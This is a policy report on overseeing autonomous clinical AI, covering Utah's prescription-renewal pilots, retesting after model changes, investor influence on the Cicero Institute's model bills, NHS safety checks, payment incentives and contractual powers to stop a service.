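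The authority also needs to know whether the service has any benefit. When the pilot began, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) to track adherence (whether patients take their medicines as prescribed), access, cost and safety, and to publish the findings. Three months later, the AI office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measures for later stages.

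The office had a reason to check safety first. But if it waits too long to measure the benefits, it may remove the doctors' check before it knows whether patients gain anything. Repeat use, which the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle calls "off the charts", shows that patients find the service convenient. At little extra cost, the office could use pharmacy records to find out whether patients have fewer days without tablets than before.

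### Testing again after every change

Trial results apply to the version of the agent tested. Doctronic's agreement allows "regular updates" and the use of clinical outcomes to train the AI, but it does not require a changed agent to return to an earlier stage. The company could pass the stage covering its first 250 patients with one model and treat the next 1,000 with another.

According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford uses the term "scope creep" for a version of this problem, in which a vendor can make large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first faced. The state's slides list checks for declining performance among several ideas for long-term regulation, so these checks may eventually be required. Patients need them from the first update, because a newer model can do worse on a particular task, as GPT-5.2 did on eating disorders.

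Not every change needs a new trial. The authority can keep a private bank of past renewals and planted cases, and rerun it whenever the company changes something:

| Change | What to do before patients use the new version |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake on the consent page | Record it |
| New instructions or a lower threshold for approving renewals | Rerun the whole bank, then return the affected drugs to prospective review for 250 renewals |
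| A new underlying model | Rerun the whole bank several times, then return every drug to prospective review |
| A new source of prescription or laboratory data | Rerun the cases that depend on it, including some with missing data |
| A new drug | Begin with shadow testing for that drug |

After each rerun, reviewers should look at every case that the old version handled safely and the new one did not, even if the overall score improved. A new version that avoids 20 needless escalations but starts renewing an unsafe drug for pregnant patients would score higher and be more dangerous.

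The company should notify the authority before each change and record which version handled each renewal. If it uses a model from another supplier, it needs a contract that forbids the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

Adding drugs may become the most common reason to retest the agent. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, which treat diabetes and obesity, once it has shown the system is safe. A good record with blood pressure tablets would not show whether the agent can tell when a patient on a GLP-1 is losing weight too quickly or has symptoms of pancreatitis. The agent would need new questions and planted cases for these drugs, and clinicians should check every renewal until it passes.

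## Finding out how investors influence adoption

A longer drug list brings an AI company more customers, and a lighter review reduces the doctors' time it needs. Investors therefore have a financial interest in the rules described so far, as do the clinicians whose work the software might replace. A financial interest does not prove influence, so an official needs to establish whether someone tried to shape a public decision and whether the decision would otherwise have been different.

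Each answer can be graded as documented if a public record shows it, plausible if the known facts fit it but also fit other explanations, or unsupported if the only evidence is the investor's interest.

### The Cicero Institute's model bill

Legislation is the easiest route to trace because the drafts are public. The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has written a model bill for lawmakers to copy, called the *AI Medical Services Act*. Idaho's version took its name from this bill. An August revision of the model bill is called the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026).

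The bill would create a new kind of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". Companies would hold the licence, which would come in three classes. Class A covers clinical services that do not rely on FDA clearance, and Class B covers products that the FDA has cleared. Class C covers therapy and coaching for people with a diagnosis, a referral or a condition they have identified themselves, so a chatbot company could treat someone based only on their own report of being depressed.

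Companies with either of the two highest levels of autonomy could prescribe any drug within their approved scope except controlled drugs, and they could write initial prescriptions. The bill has no equivalent of Utah's drug lists, although the new licensing board could limit each company to particular conditions or functions.

**The 90-day limit.** The board would have 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide. It could take 30 more if the company's data collection needed a full ethical review. If the board missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days, once a company official swore that the company met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. A deadline is a reasonable defence against officials who stall, but the board only has to meet four times a year, so it might discuss an application at only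 one meeting before time ran out.

The board would have 11 members, one of them a physician. Any rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do, or creates a new barrier to entering the market, would need a two-thirds vote, or eight members. It would also need written findings that the rule is the least restrictive way to deal with a proven safety risk. Four members could therefore block a restriction that the other seven supported.

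Loosening a rule would be much easier. Six members make a quorum, and a majority of those present can act, so four votes could be enough. The governor appoints every member and can dismiss any of them without giving a reason. The bill doesn't bar board members from owning shares in the companies they license, although a state's general ethics law might cover this.

The bill would cap non-economic damages during the provisional period, which lasts up to two years. These damages compensate for pain and grief rather than lost wages or medical bills. Each state would set the amount of the cap, which would not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The cap would matter especially in mental health. If a teenager died after a chatbot missed a crisis, the family would have lost little or no income, so most of their claim would be for non-economic damages.

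The insurer recognition clause would bar private insurers from refusing to cover a medically necessary service solely because a licensed AI company provided it, if they would cover the same service from a human. This is probably the most valuable clause for investors. Doctronic's patients in Utah pay $4 per renewal, so 100,000 renewals a year would bring in $400,000. If insurers paid a hypothetical $20 per renewal, the total would be $2 million.

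The bill also directs the state's Medicaid agency to work with the board on payment codes, pilots or coverage decisions for licensed companies. The state would pay the whole cost until the federal government agreed to share it. A legislature could therefore come under pressure to buy AI services when it thought it was only permitting them.

A less prominent clause in the bill could undo a staged rollout. The board may cap patient numbers or restrict a service to certain areas, but the company could still treat any consenting patient whom a physician certifies as "high-need". Anyone living in a federal shortage area qualifies, which includes tens of millions of Americans. The bill does not require the certifying physician to be independent of the company.

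The bill also has some good protections. It bans advertising during a consultation, makes companies report near misses and plan for the transfer of patients' data if they fail, and confirms that they owe patients a professional duty of care. The insurance requirement is weaker than it looks, because the suggested cover is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, so three large claims from one software fault could use it up.

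### Lonsdale, Cicero and 8VC

The Cicero Institute presents the bill differently to different readers. *Unleashing Clinical AI*, its memo to companies, promises "legal certainty for investors" and opportunities for start-ups to deploy highly autonomous products "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". The memo lists the two-thirds vote and the cap on damages under investor certainty, and describes the bill as a way to turn clinical AI into a billable service.

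The memo shows that Cicero wanted to attract investment. Cicero could also have wanted to help patients, so the memo does not prove bad faith. It matters more whether the people behind the bill would profit from it.

Joe Lonsdale writes in *Who am I?* that he founded the venture capital firm 8VC and is its managing partner, and that he and his wife founded Cicero in 2018. He is also Cicero's chairman. 8VC invests in healthcare and AI, among other fields.

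Lonsdale's blog also carries *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America*, an 8VC white paper by his colleagues Caliri and Kennedy. The paper proposes that states pass "Medical AI Practice Acts" to create a new class of medical licence and a board to oversee it. It sorts healthcare AI into levels 0 to 3, from administrative tools to fully autonomous ones. Cicero's bill also has a new licence, a new board and levels from L0 to L3, and both documents call the second-highest level "supervised autonomous". The overlap is too close to be a coincidence, but it does not show who borrowed from whom.

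The two plans differ on whether a licence should depend on the FDA. Caliri and Kennedy, who are analysts at 8VC, would license only AI that the FDA has approved, and they write that the FDA treats all autonomous healthcare AI as a medical device. Cicero's Class A licence would not depend on FDA clearance. The bill states that it does not authorise anything federal law expressly prohibits, so a start-up that relied on the memo could get a state licence and still break federal device law. Caliri and Kennedy are therefore the better guide on this point.

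It is harder to show which of 8VC's companies would gain. The white paper names Commure, Candid Health and Hello Patient as makers of administrative AI, and 8VC has led funding rounds at the last two. But their products handle billing and patient scheduling, which the bill's licensing system does not cover, so the direct benefit to them looks small.

The bill could do more for companies that coach or advise patients. Most would be exempt from licensing but could apply voluntarily to be paid separately for their services. Caliri and Kennedy write that payment is the main obstacle for such companies, naming Omada, Superpower and Citizen, and that the uncertainty deters investors. 8VC could also profit by investing in autonomous products after a law passed.

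The shared leadership of 8VC and Cicero and the push for new laws are documented. 8VC could plausibly profit in the future, but the claim that Cicero wrote the bill to enrich a particular company is unsupported. A legislator could settle much of this by asking 8VC for a list of its healthcare holdings before a hearing.

### How far the bill spread

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members include state lawmakers and companies, distributes model bills across the country. Its website has carried a member's draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, that closely follows Cicero's text. The draft keeps the 90-day limit and the two-thirds vote, but gives most decisions to a state official advised by a nine-member board. The official could loosen the rules alone, but would need the agreement of six board members to tighten them or to adopt any safety benchmark that restricts AI's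 scope.

The draft also changes several protections for patients. Cicero's earlier text requires companies to keep a copy of every version of their software for two years, so that investigators can replay a decision. The draft exempts parts that the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model. Many products depend on such a model, so investigators might be unable to reproduce the reply that hurt a patient. The draft also drops a ban on nudging patients towards particular drugs for profit. However, it makes the provisional period at least two years in most cases, and requires insurance to take account of how many patients a company serves.

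A draft bill's presence on ALEC's website does not mean that ALEC has endorsed it. ALEC approved 74 model policies at its July 2026 meeting, and the Clinical AI Services Act was not among them. ALEC did approve a different bill on AI in mental health, which would require disclosure to users, set a liability standard and give legal protection to developers who voluntarily follow certain practices.

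Two states took up Cicero's text in March 2026. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* matches it in the make-up of its 11-member board, its two-thirds vote and much of its wording. When a group of House lawmakers advanced the bill, Cicero's lobbyist was the only person who spoke in favour, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026), and argued that autonomous AI could help underserved areas. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, opposed the bill because it lacked physician oversight. The last action listed in BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) is a committee meeting on 1 April.

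Iowa's drafters appear to have introduced a gap when they adapted the text. Cicero's table groups "Chronic / Non-Critical" conditions together, but Iowa's bill requires a licence for supervised AI to treat conditions that are "both chronic and noncritical". A sore throat is noncritical but not chronic, so an agent that prescribed antibiotics for one under a doctor's supervision would be on neither the list of services that need a licence nor the list of those that don't.

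Cicero played an even more direct role in Idaho. The Idaho House Business Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record that Tim Frost of Cicero Action, the institute's lobbying affiliate, presented House Bill 945 to the committee on 27 March. Members asked about human oversight, hacking and whether the board would include technology experts, then voted to hold the bill in committee, two days after its introduction. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026) lists no later action.

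Some of the opposition in Idaho came from the free-market right. In *House Bill 945*, Miller (2026) scored the bill at minus six for the Idaho Freedom Foundation because it would create a new board, fees and penalties. Miller also counted the insurance, bond and background check requirements as barriers to business. The bill would impose a licence and several duties on companies that currently have neither, so it is not simple deregulation.

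There is documentary evidence that Cicero influenced the text of both bills, but none that it affected patients' care, because neither bill's record shows a vote by the full House.

### Cicero's case for the bill

The Cicero Institute's main argument is that shortages already hurt people. Its summary accompanying the earlier bill says that delay is a choice to let that harm continue. Cicero also argues that people will use AI for medical problems whatever lawmakers do, so the choice is between licensed services and unregulated apps. *The AI Clinical Services Act*, its public summary of the revised bill, adds that licensed AI could take over routine diagnosis and screening, freeing doctors for complex cases, particularly in rural areas.

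Doctors and therapists earn their living from work that AI might do more cheaply, and they often dominate the boards that decide who else may do that work. Cicero proposes the two-thirds vote so that the board cannot restrict AI merely to protect those incomes.

Caliri and Kennedy give an example of a standard that may have been too high. The FDA required a product that looks for diabetic eye disease to catch at least 85% of cases, while studies found that eye specialists catch between 33% and 77%. Only about half of eligible Medicare patients get screened. These investors rightly argue that regulators should compare AI with the care people actually receive, and that monitoring after approval should improve. They cite a review in which 60 of about 950 AI devices were later recalled.

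Cicero's case is weaker on how patients would be protected. Cicero claims that people harmed by unregulated apps have no recourse, but the federal court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed a product claim over a chatbot to proceed. Cicero also predicts that competition from AI will lower the cost of care, but insurers could instead pay for consultations that patients would not otherwise have had. The shortages are a reason to test these services quickly, but not to require eight votes for a safety rule when relaxing it could need only four.

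### Clinicians also have something to lose

The professions deserve the same scrutiny as investors. Caliri and Kennedy call the National Association of Social Workers a "cartel" and blame it for Illinois's ban on AI therapy. The association's Illinois chapter publicly supported the law, and its members stand to gain when the state bans a cheaper competitor. However, it is unknown whether the ban would have failed without the association, and reports of chatbots harming young people gave legislators another reason to act.

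Doctors have a longer record of protecting their own role. The American Medical Association (AMA) has campaigned for years against letting nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision. Yet a 2018 Cochrane review by Laurant and colleagues found that, for many patients, trained nurses in primary care achieved results similar to or better than those of doctors. That dispute is a good reason to ask the AMA for evidence when it calls for a doctor to supervise AI.

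The AMA also opposes the corporate practice of medicine, in which a company rather than a doctor controls treatment. In June 2026 its delegates adopted a broad new policy on this, whose stated aim is to protect doctors' autonomy and patients' care from corporate influence (AMA, *National Advocacy Update*, 2026). Cicero's bill would partly waive state bans on corporate practice so that an AI company could hold a licence and bill for its services. The bans can protect patients from a company that puts profit first, but they also protect doctors from competition. An official cannot separate these two effects by asking doctors about their motives.

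A better approach is to ask each side what evidence would change its mind. A medical association should be able to say how low the error rate must be for it to accept AI renewals without prior approval, and an AI company should be able to say how high the rate must be for it to withdraw its product. If either side can't answer, the official has learned that safety data alone won't change that side's position.

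### Who funds the companies

Doctronic raised $20 million in 2025 in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. Union Square Ventures had led an earlier round. The Utah pilot began in January 2026, so its results cannot have attracted the 2025 investment, although the prospect of a deal with the state might have.

Legion announced a $17 million funding round after Utah had agreed to its pilot. This timing makes it plausible that state approval helped Legion raise the money, but investors could equally have been impressed by its existing psychiatric practice or by the growth of AI generally.

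Investors would have good reason to value such an approval, because it lets a company do something that its rivals in other states cannot and suggests that officials have examined the product. The limits on advertising in the Doctronic agreement might not cover private presentations to investors, so the next agreement should cover both advertising and these presentations.

A private company's investors can be hard to identify. When an American start-up such as Nolla raises money, it usually files a short notice called Form D with the federal securities regulator. The notice gives the amount raised and the names of directors and executives, but it doesn't have to name the investors. In Britain, Companies House publishes shareholder lists and the names of people who control more than a quarter of a company. If a shareholder is an investment fund, those records won't identify the fund's own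 investors.

Officials should ask the company for a list of its main investors and ask whether any of its funding depends on the state's decision. Some investors pay in instalments as a company reaches agreed targets. If state approval is one of those targets, a delay of a few weeks could cost the company millions, and its negotiators will be under pressure that officials can't see.

### Studies and advice from suppliers

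Company research can influence a decision without any lobbying. The clearest example is Doctronic's study of urgent care consultations, which reportedly impressed Utah's Department of Commerce even though it included no prescription renewals. The study plausibly affected the state's decision, and a memo citing it as a reason for the agreement would document that effect.

Studies with company authors don't always favor the company's product, as Limbic's workbook trial showed. The greater danger is that officials will see only the studies a company chooses to show them. Asking for every completed study, including unpublished ones, costs nothing and would reveal more than a general declaration of interests.

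Limbic has also worked in a documented partnership with the NHS Confederation, a membership body for organisations that plan and provide NHS care, on guidance about AI for mental health services. There are sensible reasons for this, since few people outside the suppliers have much experience of using AI in Talking Therapies, but the guidance's readers include Limbic's potential customers.

Commissioners can check such guidance by seeing which products would meet its criteria. For example, Limbic Access has a Class IIa medical device certificate, which many chatbots lack. A recommendation that services require this certificate would favour Limbic and also protect patients. Limbic would also benefit if services were advised to look for published evidence of higher recovery rates but not randomised trials, and this would be much less justified. Commissioners should also look for questions that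 the guidance leaves out, such as how the product compares with a workbook or what it would cost to switch supplier.

There is no evidence that the partnership has led any NHS body to buy from Limbic. Limbic was already widely used in Talking Therapies, and NHS bodies may have bought its referral chatbot because it saved staff time.

### The Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, has pressed the British government to use more AI and make better use of NHS data. Its proposals include a digital health record for every citizen and a trust to manage researchers' access to NHS data. The institute's largest known donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman* reported in 2025 that he had given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. The institute says it decides its policies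 independently of its donors.

Oracle has a clear commercial interest in some of these proposals because in 2022 it bought Cerner, which supplies electronic record systems to NHS hospitals. The funding and the proposals are both documented, and it is plausible that the funding shaped the proposals.

But Blair wanted national electronic records long before Ellison's donations. His government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002, with a shared patient record as one of its main aims. Ellison's money may have paid for more staff and more reports on an idea Blair already favoured. That would still be influence, because ministers hear well-funded ideas more often than poorly funded ones, but the money would not have changed Blair's mind.

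The link to therapy chatbots and prescribing agents is much weaker. Better records would make renewal agents safer, as the case of the heart failure patient with high potassium showed, and might speed up their adoption, but this effect is indirect. A claim that Ellison's donations led the NHS to adopt AI therapy is unsupported.

### The rise and fall of Babylon Health

Babylon Health is an example of political enthusiasm coming before evidence. Ali Parsa founded the company in London in 2013. In November 2017 it launched GP at Hand, an NHS service that offered video appointments with doctors and an AI symptom checker. Patients had to leave their existing GP practice to join, and more than 100,000 eventually did.

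In June 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for trainee GPs, compared with an average pass mark of 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners rejected the comparison with doctors. In November, Fraser, Coiera and Wong concluded in *The Lancet* that Babylon's study did not show that its system would outperform doctors in realistic conditions, and that the system might do worse. David Watkins, a cancer doctor, repeatedly posted examples of the chatbot mishandling symptoms such as chest pain, and Babylon publicly called him a troll.

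Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018 and soon said that he used GP at Hand. He wanted it to be available to everyone. That November, he praised Babylon, the company behind the service, in an interview in a newspaper supplement that Babylon had sponsored. NHS officials had blocked GP at Hand from expanding to Birmingham because of safety concerns, but they withdrew their objection in early 2019.

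Hancock's support cannot explain the original NHS contract, because GP at Hand had opened eight months before he became health secretary. His support may have helped Babylon expand, or Babylon may simply have answered the officials' concerns. Only their correspondence could show which explanation is right.

Babylon also made agreements with hospitals, including a ten-year partnership with the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust in 2020 that ended after about two years. The company listed in New York in 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion and ran out of money within two years. In August 2023 its British business went into administration, and eMed bought the main parts for £500,000. GP at Hand continued under its new owner, so its patients kept their doctors.

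Babylon's collapse does not prove that its AI was unsafe, because the company lost large sums in the United States, where it had agreed to cover patients' care for fixed payments. The lesson for buyers is that neither a minister's praise nor a high valuation was a reliable sign that the product worked or that the company would last.

### Did influence change the decision?

Comparing dates is the quickest way to test a claim of influence. Utah created its AI office in 2024 and signed the Doctronic agreement in October 2025. Cicero's model bill reached Iowa and Idaho in March 2026, so it cannot explain either decision. Utah may instead have influenced Cicero, because Utah's pilot gave Cicero a working example of the trial period it proposes. Other people with a financial interest could still have influenced Utah earlier.

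The table grades each route separately for the attempt and for its effect.

| Route | Attempt to influence | Effect on a public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero's bill in Iowa and Idaho | Documented | Documented for the bills' wording, unsupported for patients' care |
| Cicero's bill in Utah | Unsupported | Ruled out by the dates for the AI office and the Doctronic agreement |
| 8VC's white paper | Documented | Plausible for Cicero's bill |
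| Doctronic's own study | Documented | Plausible |
| Limbic's work on NHS guidance | Documented | Unsupported |
| Ellison's funding of the Tony Blair Institute | Plausible | Plausible for health records, unsupported for AI therapy |
| Hancock's praise for Babylon | Documented | Plausible for its expansion, ruled out for its first contract |
| Utah's medical board | Documented | Documented for the drug list |

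The best-documented effect on a service that patients were using, shown in the last row, came from clinicians rather than investors. Their criticism led Utah's AI office to propose removing flecainide from Doctronic's list, and the change almost certainly made patients safer. Influence can improve a decision, so an official who finds it still has to judge the decision on its merits.

### Records that would show influence

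Officials and investors often agree, but their agreement proves little about influence. A governor who favours new technology may approve an AI pilot without hearing from any investor. To show influence, an investigator needs evidence that an official's position changed after contact with an interested party, and that nothing else explains the change.

The most useful records are successive drafts of the law or agreement, with the name of the person who made each edit. They may show, for example, that a company's lawyer inserted the clause limiting the company's duty to report harm. An unusual phrase or error that appears in both a lobbyist's draft and the final text is strong evidence of copying.

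The next evidence to examine is internal advice. If a state's pharmacists recommended excluding a drug but it stayed on the list after officials met the company, that is much clearer evidence of influence than the final list alone. Officials' calendars can establish when the meeting took place. In a purchase, the equivalent records are evaluators' scores for each bidder, any later changes to those scores, and the products the buyer considered and rejected.

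Investigators who request records of emails from venture capital firms should request the same records for groups they agree with, such as medical associations. Otherwise they will find only investors' influence, and might miss that a doctors' group wrote the amendment that killed a bill.

Public registers help, but they have large gaps. Iowa makes lobbyists declare whether they support or oppose each bill, so anyone can see who took a position on House Study Bill 766. Britain's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a technology company's own employees can lobby ministers without appearing on it. The government also publishes lists of ministerial meetings, but these usually describe the subject in only a few words. Freedom-of-information requests can provide some of the missing detail if officials kept notes.

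## Buying a system and keeping the power to stop it

Records of influence usually emerge after a public body has signed a contract. A buyer or licensing body has more power before then, because a company that wants a contract will accept conditions it would resist a year later.

### Declaring interests

Everyone who writes the specification, scores the bids or evaluates the product should declare any shares they have held in the supplier, its investors or its competitors in the past three years, and any fees, research funding or job offers they have had from them in that time. The authority should publish these declarations with its decision. People with money at stake can still give evidence, but they shouldn't score bids or vote. In England, the Procurement Act 2023 requires public buyers to assess conflicts of interest, and separate rules cover purchases of healthcare services.

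Excluding everyone with any connection would leave too few experts. Utah is already looking for more. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026) invites health professionals to join a roster of reviewers for AI proposals. The state has also published a partial list of its healthcare AI advisers. It includes a professor at the University of Utah, whose health system has signed an agreement with the AI office. The professor's role isn't improper, but the state should publish the full list and each adviser's interests.

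### Utah's outside evaluators

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced outside evaluators for its health pilots. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health are among the organisations that have agreed with the state's AI office "to test tools and report back". The office describes its evaluators as technical auditing firms and academic health organisations. They review de-identified records of the agents' decisions and try to break the safeguards. Evaluators approved by the office will also vet new proposals before launch.

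The office's FAQ does not specify who pays the evaluators or whether they may publish findings unfavorable to a company. Both affect how far the results can be trusted. The two health systems have relevant expertise, but they employ doctors whose work the agents could replace, which could bias them against the agents. They could also become customers, which could bias them in the agents' favor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, requires the company to de-identify individual records before outside validators see them. This protects privacy, but an evaluator with only those records could see that an agent ignored a warning sign without being able to find out whether the patient later bled or went to hospital. A trusted public body, such as the state health department,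 could match the records to hospital data and remove the names before passing them to evaluators.

An authority that commissions an evaluation should choose and pay the evaluator itself. It can charge applicants a fee to cover the cost, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The evaluator needs records of every request, including those that patients abandoned. The company should have about 30 days before publication to correct errors and identify trade secrets, but no power to block publication.

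The authority should also write the pass mark into the contract before anyone sees results. Otherwise, the company will argue that whatever it achieved was enough. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, considers proving that the tools work a bigger obstacle than policy. But in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), he asks whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and says nobody knows.

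### Publishing results and changes

Utah publishes its signed agreements and reports to the legislature each year. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy treats application materials as protected records and lets companies claim business confidentiality, according to its *Contact Us* page. An outsider can read what a company promised but may not see the evidence behind it. For example, Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The authority should rely on such a figure only if it publishes the study behind it.

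Nolla's agreement also requires the company to hand over any federal permits on request. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in the same article whether the product is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had authorised it. The office could ask the company both questions and publish the answers.

The authority should be just as open about changes to an agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires Doctronic's agent to complete 250 prescriptions in each medication group, instead of 250 in total, before it can leave the first phase. This is a clear improvement, but the office's FAQ gives neither the date of the change nor the reason. The office also agreed with Doctronic to postpone some of the data collection. A contract should list the required measures and their deadlines, and the authority should publish the reason for any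 delay.

### What the NHS checks

The NHS splits its checks between the supplier, the buyer and national bodies. Its clinical safety standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers to keep a log of possible hazards and produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. A clinician trained in software safety must approve the work. DCB0160 imposes similar duties on the organisation that uses the software, because a safe product can become dangerous in a service where nobody reads its alerts.

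The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) cover clinical safety, data protection, cybersecurity, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) considers whether a treatment works and is worth its cost. In 2023 it conditionally recommended several digital therapies for adults with anxiety or depression, to be used with support from a trained practitioner while the companies collected more evidence.

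| Check | Who does most of the work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | The supplier | Hazards that the supplier did not think of |
| DCB0160 | The NHS body using the product | Faults hidden inside the supplier's model |
| DTAC | The supplier answers and the buyer reviews | Whether patients recover |
| NICE early assessment | NICE, using existing studies | Later versions and products it did not assess |
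| Utah's outside evaluators | Firms and institutions approved by the state | Harm that appears only in hospital records |

The first three checks depend heavily on organisations that want the project to go ahead. They are still worthwhile, because writing down the hazards forces people to decide who will deal with each one. But passing them is not evidence that a chatbot is better than a workbook. An NHS body that commissions its own evaluation would supply missing evidence on whether it is.

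Buyers also need to check the device class of each product. Limbic lists Limbic Care as a Class I device, while its referral chatbot is Class IIa, so a buyer shouldn't assume that outside scrutiny of one product covers the other.

### What each way of paying rewards

Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Public payment may come next, since Senator Bill Cassidy has drafted a bill that would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical task on its own (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*).

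Suppose a prescription-renewal company earns $4 for each renewal its agent completes and nothing for a case it escalates. The company also employs the doctors who handle escalated cases, at $8 per case. If the agent escalates 280 of 1,000 requests, as Doctronic's did in its first five months, the company earns $2,880, spends $2,240 on doctors and keeps $640. If it makes the agent less cautious, so that only 180 cases reach a doctor, it keeps $1,840. Each avoided escalation adds $12 to its profit, because it earns a $4 fee and saves $8 on a doctor. A company that tests several settings and keeps the most profitable one will therefore drift towards less cautious settings, even if nobody intends harm.

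The table uses the same doctor's cost to compare other ways of paying.

| Payment | Gain from avoiding one escalation | What else it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| $4 per completed renewal | $12 | Short supplies |
| $5 per month | $8 | Keeping accounts open, whether or not patients benefit |
| $40 per new patient | $8 | Signing up many people and doing little for them |
| A bonus for a good outcome | $8, minus any bonus lost through worse care | Choosing patients who would do well anyway |
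| A flat fee per request, with the authority paying the doctors | $0 | Escalating cases the agent could have settled |

A $4 fee per renewal rewards short supplies, because twelve 30-day renewals bring in $48 a year, while four 90-day renewals bring in $16. A 30-day limit is a good precaution for some drugs, so clinicians should set the length of supply before the company sets its price.

Payment by outcome is hard to design fairly because some patients recover without treatment. In the earlier therapy example, 20 of every 100 people on a waitlist did so. If an authority paid £200 for each recovery, the supplier of a chatbot with no effect would earn £4,000 per 100 patients. If the supplier recruited milder cases, half of whom would recover anyway, it would earn £10,000. The authority should pay only for recoveries beyond the number in a randomly chosen comparison group.

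For renewals, the flat fee is better. At 64 cents per request, the company in the example would still keep $640 and the authority would pay the doctors $2,240. The total would still be $2,880, but the company would no longer gain by escalating less. If escalations fell safely to 180, the authority would save $800. Reviewers should check a sample of escalated cases to see whether the agent is escalating requests it could safely handle, but the contract shouldn't include a bonus for reducing escalations.

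Utah's AI office says its agreements are written so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That is the right goal, but it's hard to see how the Doctronic pilot achieves it when Doctronic employs the reviewing doctors. The office could publish what patients pay when the agent escalates their case to a doctor, and who pays the doctor.

### Controlling changes and stopping the service

Limbic's catalogue entry describes a sensible internal process for changing its products, in which several team members review a plan that includes a risk analysis. The entry doesn't promise customers a veto. A contract should name the version the authority has accepted, require 30 days' notice of any change that could affect clinical decisions, and let the authority refuse the change. The supplier should also be able to restore the previous version within hours. Urgent security repairs need an exception,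 with notice the same day.

Utah may soon require hospitals to keep some of these records. Nonalgorithmic describes a draft law that the AI office posted on 24 November. Hospitals would have to write down, for each AI tool:

- which version is running
- how much the tool does before a clinician decides
- which patients it is used on
- who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it
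- who hears about failures
- who is legally responsible

From 28 December, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. Buyers who want that information will have to ask for it in the contract.

The draft also defines meaningful review in a way any buyer could copy. Before an output reaches a patient, a licensed clinician must judge it for that patient and have the power to change it. Review doesn't count if it covers only a sample, if the output goes ahead unless the clinician intervenes, or if the reviewer has too many cases or too little time. By this definition, Doctronic's later stages have no meaningful review, and neither does a chatbot like Limbic Care that replies to patients instantly. Utah would allow such systems only under a temporary agreement with the state.

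The office can end that agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in taking part. In pilots that start new treatments, the company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and the report triggers an immediate return to full physician review. Nolla's 12 months begin only when the product becomes available to customers, which avoids the pressure that Doctronic's earlier start date created.

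An NHS buyer can write similar powers into a contract, but using them is harder if the service depends on the software. A Talking Therapies service that has cut its intake staff can't easily switch off its referral chatbot. The buyer should therefore rehearse a shutdown twice a year, for example by running the service without the product for a day, and keep enough staff to do so. It should also be able to suspend the software's use for one drug or one group of patients without closing the whole service.

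### When a supplier closes or goes bankrupt

Woebot shut its app on 30 June 2025, despite strong evidence and a good reputation. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements were a large part of the reason. The closure was orderly, unlike the collapse of Babylon Health, but people who relied on the app still lost it, and nobody could take over a course of treatment halfway through without knowing what the patient had already done.

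Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to users' data when a vendor fails. The company sold AI companions rather than treatment, but users often told them private things. Once valued at more than $1 billion, it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of young users, as Futurism (October 2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. State attorneys general then objected to the sale of user chats, as TechSpot (November 2026) reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needs court approval. Character.AI (December 2026) said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the service would keep running and that the buyer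 would receive adults' data but not the data of users under 18.

A promise in a privacy policy is weak protection, because an American bankruptcy court can sometimes approve a sale that breaks it. Nolla's stricter agreement bans the company from selling or transferring user data, and its exceptions don't include a sale of the business, but creditors could still contest the ban in court. The authority is safest if it controls the records itself and lets the supplier process them only on its instructions. NHS bodies can do this under British data protection law, which also lets them require the supplier to return or delete the data when the service ends.

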